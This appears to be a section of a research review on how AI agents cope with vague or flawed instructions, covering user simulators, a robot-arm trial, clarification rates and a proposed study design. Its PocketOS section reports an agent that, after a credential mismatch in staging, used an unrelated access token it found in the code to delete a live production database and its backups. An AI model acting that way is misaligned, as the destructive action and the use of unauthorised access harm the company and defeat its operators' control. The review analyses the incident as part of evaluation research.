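The simulated customers were easier to help. They often gave their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, and people in 15 percent. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following their role-play instructions.

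*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones, using GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with a simulated user, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent. This made the average success rate with the simulated user 50 percent by design across the 18 tasks. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, only about five points lower.

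The gaps were larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people on tasks it had always failed with the simulator. On tasks it had solved in three of five simulator runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate ones look easier.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the gap, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to represent the simulator's results. Rerunning the simulator on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the users.

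The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, it was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate varied among real users too. Among the American participants, it was 50.6 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

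Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated users but only 24 percent of those with people. Most failures with people began with the user, for example when the user misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. An agent that deals well with a precise simulator may not have learned to notice such mistakes.

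Neither study degraded the customers' instructions, so the results apply only indirectly to benchmarks such as LHAW. LHAW's simulated user reveals only the details the agent asks about, which removes one of the advantages Zhou and colleagues found. But it always answers, whereas a real requester may be away or give only half an answer. Claude Opus 4.5's 31-point gain from asking questions in LHAW could therefore be smaller with real people.

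People may also disagree with the scoring program about what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged the agent successful in 71 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it had marked as successes. Some of this disagreement arises because a customer may not notice a wrong database entry, and some because the program accepts only one outcome.

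### Two earphones and a robot arm

Qu and colleagues tried one of VagueBench's ideas on a physical robot, a small six-jointed arm with a gripper and a camera, controlled by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the full instruction, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table," and in 1 of 10 with the shorter "put the earphones on the table."

Fisher's exact test suits such small numbers. It takes the total of six successes in 20 trials as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the two instructions. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*,

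*p* = 2 × [C(10, 5) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 6) × C(10, 0)] / C(20, 6) ≈ 0.14

Chance would produce a gap this large about 14 percent of the time, so the trial is only suggestive. With the same success rates over 20 trials per instruction, that figure would have been about 1.4 percent. The result is also compatible with a smaller effect, such as the same model's 15-point drop in simulation.

A second problem is that the two instructions may not mean the same thing. The short one omits the number of earphones and their location. If the scene contains exactly two earphones, one on each cube, a person would probably respond to both instructions in the same way. If there are others nearby, "the earphones" could mean all of them, and the cubes identify the right ones. Qu and colleagues report that the robot often picked the wrong objects and that similar-looking objects made the task harder. This suggests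 that the words they removed may have helped to identify the target.

Even the full instruction is somewhat unclear, because "on the table" could describe where the cubes already are, which would leave the robot with no destination. Qu and colleagues report that annotators checked the simulated tasks, but they don't report a check for this pair.

More trials with this pair of instructions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether short instructions cause trouble for robots in general. To test that, researchers would need many pairs of instructions, several arrangements of objects, and people who attempt the short versions in the same scenes.

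### The PocketOS database

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, on April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. He said it deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

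According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed every operation, including deletion.

Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them from its dashboard, but not when software requested them. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's explanation that a deletion requested this way ran immediately, "with no way to undo it." Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to software requests.

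Ji and colleagues, who based UnderSpecBench's tasks partly on incidents, describe this one as a case of missing scope, in which the user meant the agent to work only in staging but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. This is reasonable, but Crane's account also fits other readings. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and it later said "I violated every principle I was given," according to PC Gamer's headline. If it did have relevant rules, part of the problem was that it didn't follow them. However, a model's explanation of its own past behavior is weak evidence.

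It is also unclear whether a better instruction would have prevented the deletion. The agent might have disobeyed an explicit order to stay in staging, or treated the volume as part of staging. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the deletion regardless of the instruction.

The incident shows that an agent doing ordinary work can destroy a company's live data. Such incidents are useful for choosing which failures to test, but not for estimating how common they are. An estimate would also require the number of comparable tasks that agents completed without such a failure. Reporters also rarely cover an agent that almost deleted a database, or one that stopped to ask.

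### How often deployed agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public data on agents' questions. It is a growing collection that now holds almost 18,000 coding sessions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Users interrupted it in about 4.5 percent of turns, and they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 percent of turns. *RealSWE* used an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and Tang and colleagues drew about a quarter of their sessions from it.

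Anthropic, by contrast, found that Claude pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks about twice as often on highly complex tasks as on simple ones, according to TechRadar. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the share of questions in their data is much lower than in Anthropic's. The difference could be because their data include only developers who agreed to publish their sessions, or because the two teams counted pauses differently.

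A rate of 3 percent sounds low next to benchmark results. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 32 percent of runs when the goal was missing. But a turn is only one exchange, while a benchmark run is a whole task. If each turn had an independent 3 percent chance of a question, a session with five turns would include at least one question about 14 percent of the time:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

Many real turns also need no question, because the developer has asked for something simple or has just explained it. To judge whether agents ask too rarely, researchers would have to label the turns that lacked an important detail and count questions only in those. The frequent corrections suggest that agents miss chances to ask, but some occur because the agent made a programming error or the developer changed their mind.

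### Testing whether benchmark scores predict failures

The benchmark teams measure how much agents' performance drops when instructions are flawed, and Tang and colleagues measure what goes wrong in real sessions. None of them tests whether the two are correlated. That would be hard to do with the existing logs, because one of Tang and colleagues' two datasets doesn't record which model the developer used, and Claude models wrote about 95 percent of the labeled responses in the other.

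A suitable study would start with perhaps 20 pairings of model and harness. Researchers would test each one on the same tasks with complete and with damaged instructions. They would then assign the pairings at random to real sessions with consenting developers, so that the more careful developers or the easier projects didn't all end up with the same agent. Reviewers who didn't know which agent was involved would record the failures. For each pairing *i*, the researchers could then estimate

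failure rateᵢ = *a* + *b* × reference scoreᵢ + *c* × loss from damageᵢ + errorᵢ

The equation includes the reference score because a generally capable agent would probably do well both on the benchmark and in use. If *c* is clearly positive, agents whose scores drop more when instructions are damaged also fail more in practice than their ordinary scores would predict. If *c* is close to zero, the damaged tasks add little to what an ordinary benchmark already predicts about failure in practice.

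The number of agents limits such a study more than the number of sessions does. Even a simple correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant with 20 pairings, and about 0.88 with the five pairings in UnderSpecBench.

It also matters which failure researchers measure. At the rate in Tang and colleagues' data, 10,000 sessions with one agent would produce only about five cases of damage that is hard to reverse, too few to compare agents. Misread requests are common enough, but researchers would need to define them in advance, because a benchmark could predict one measure of them well and another badly. Baumann and colleagues found some form of pushback after 46 percent of prompts, whereas Tang and colleagues, who required clear evidence of a breakdown, found about five episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions.
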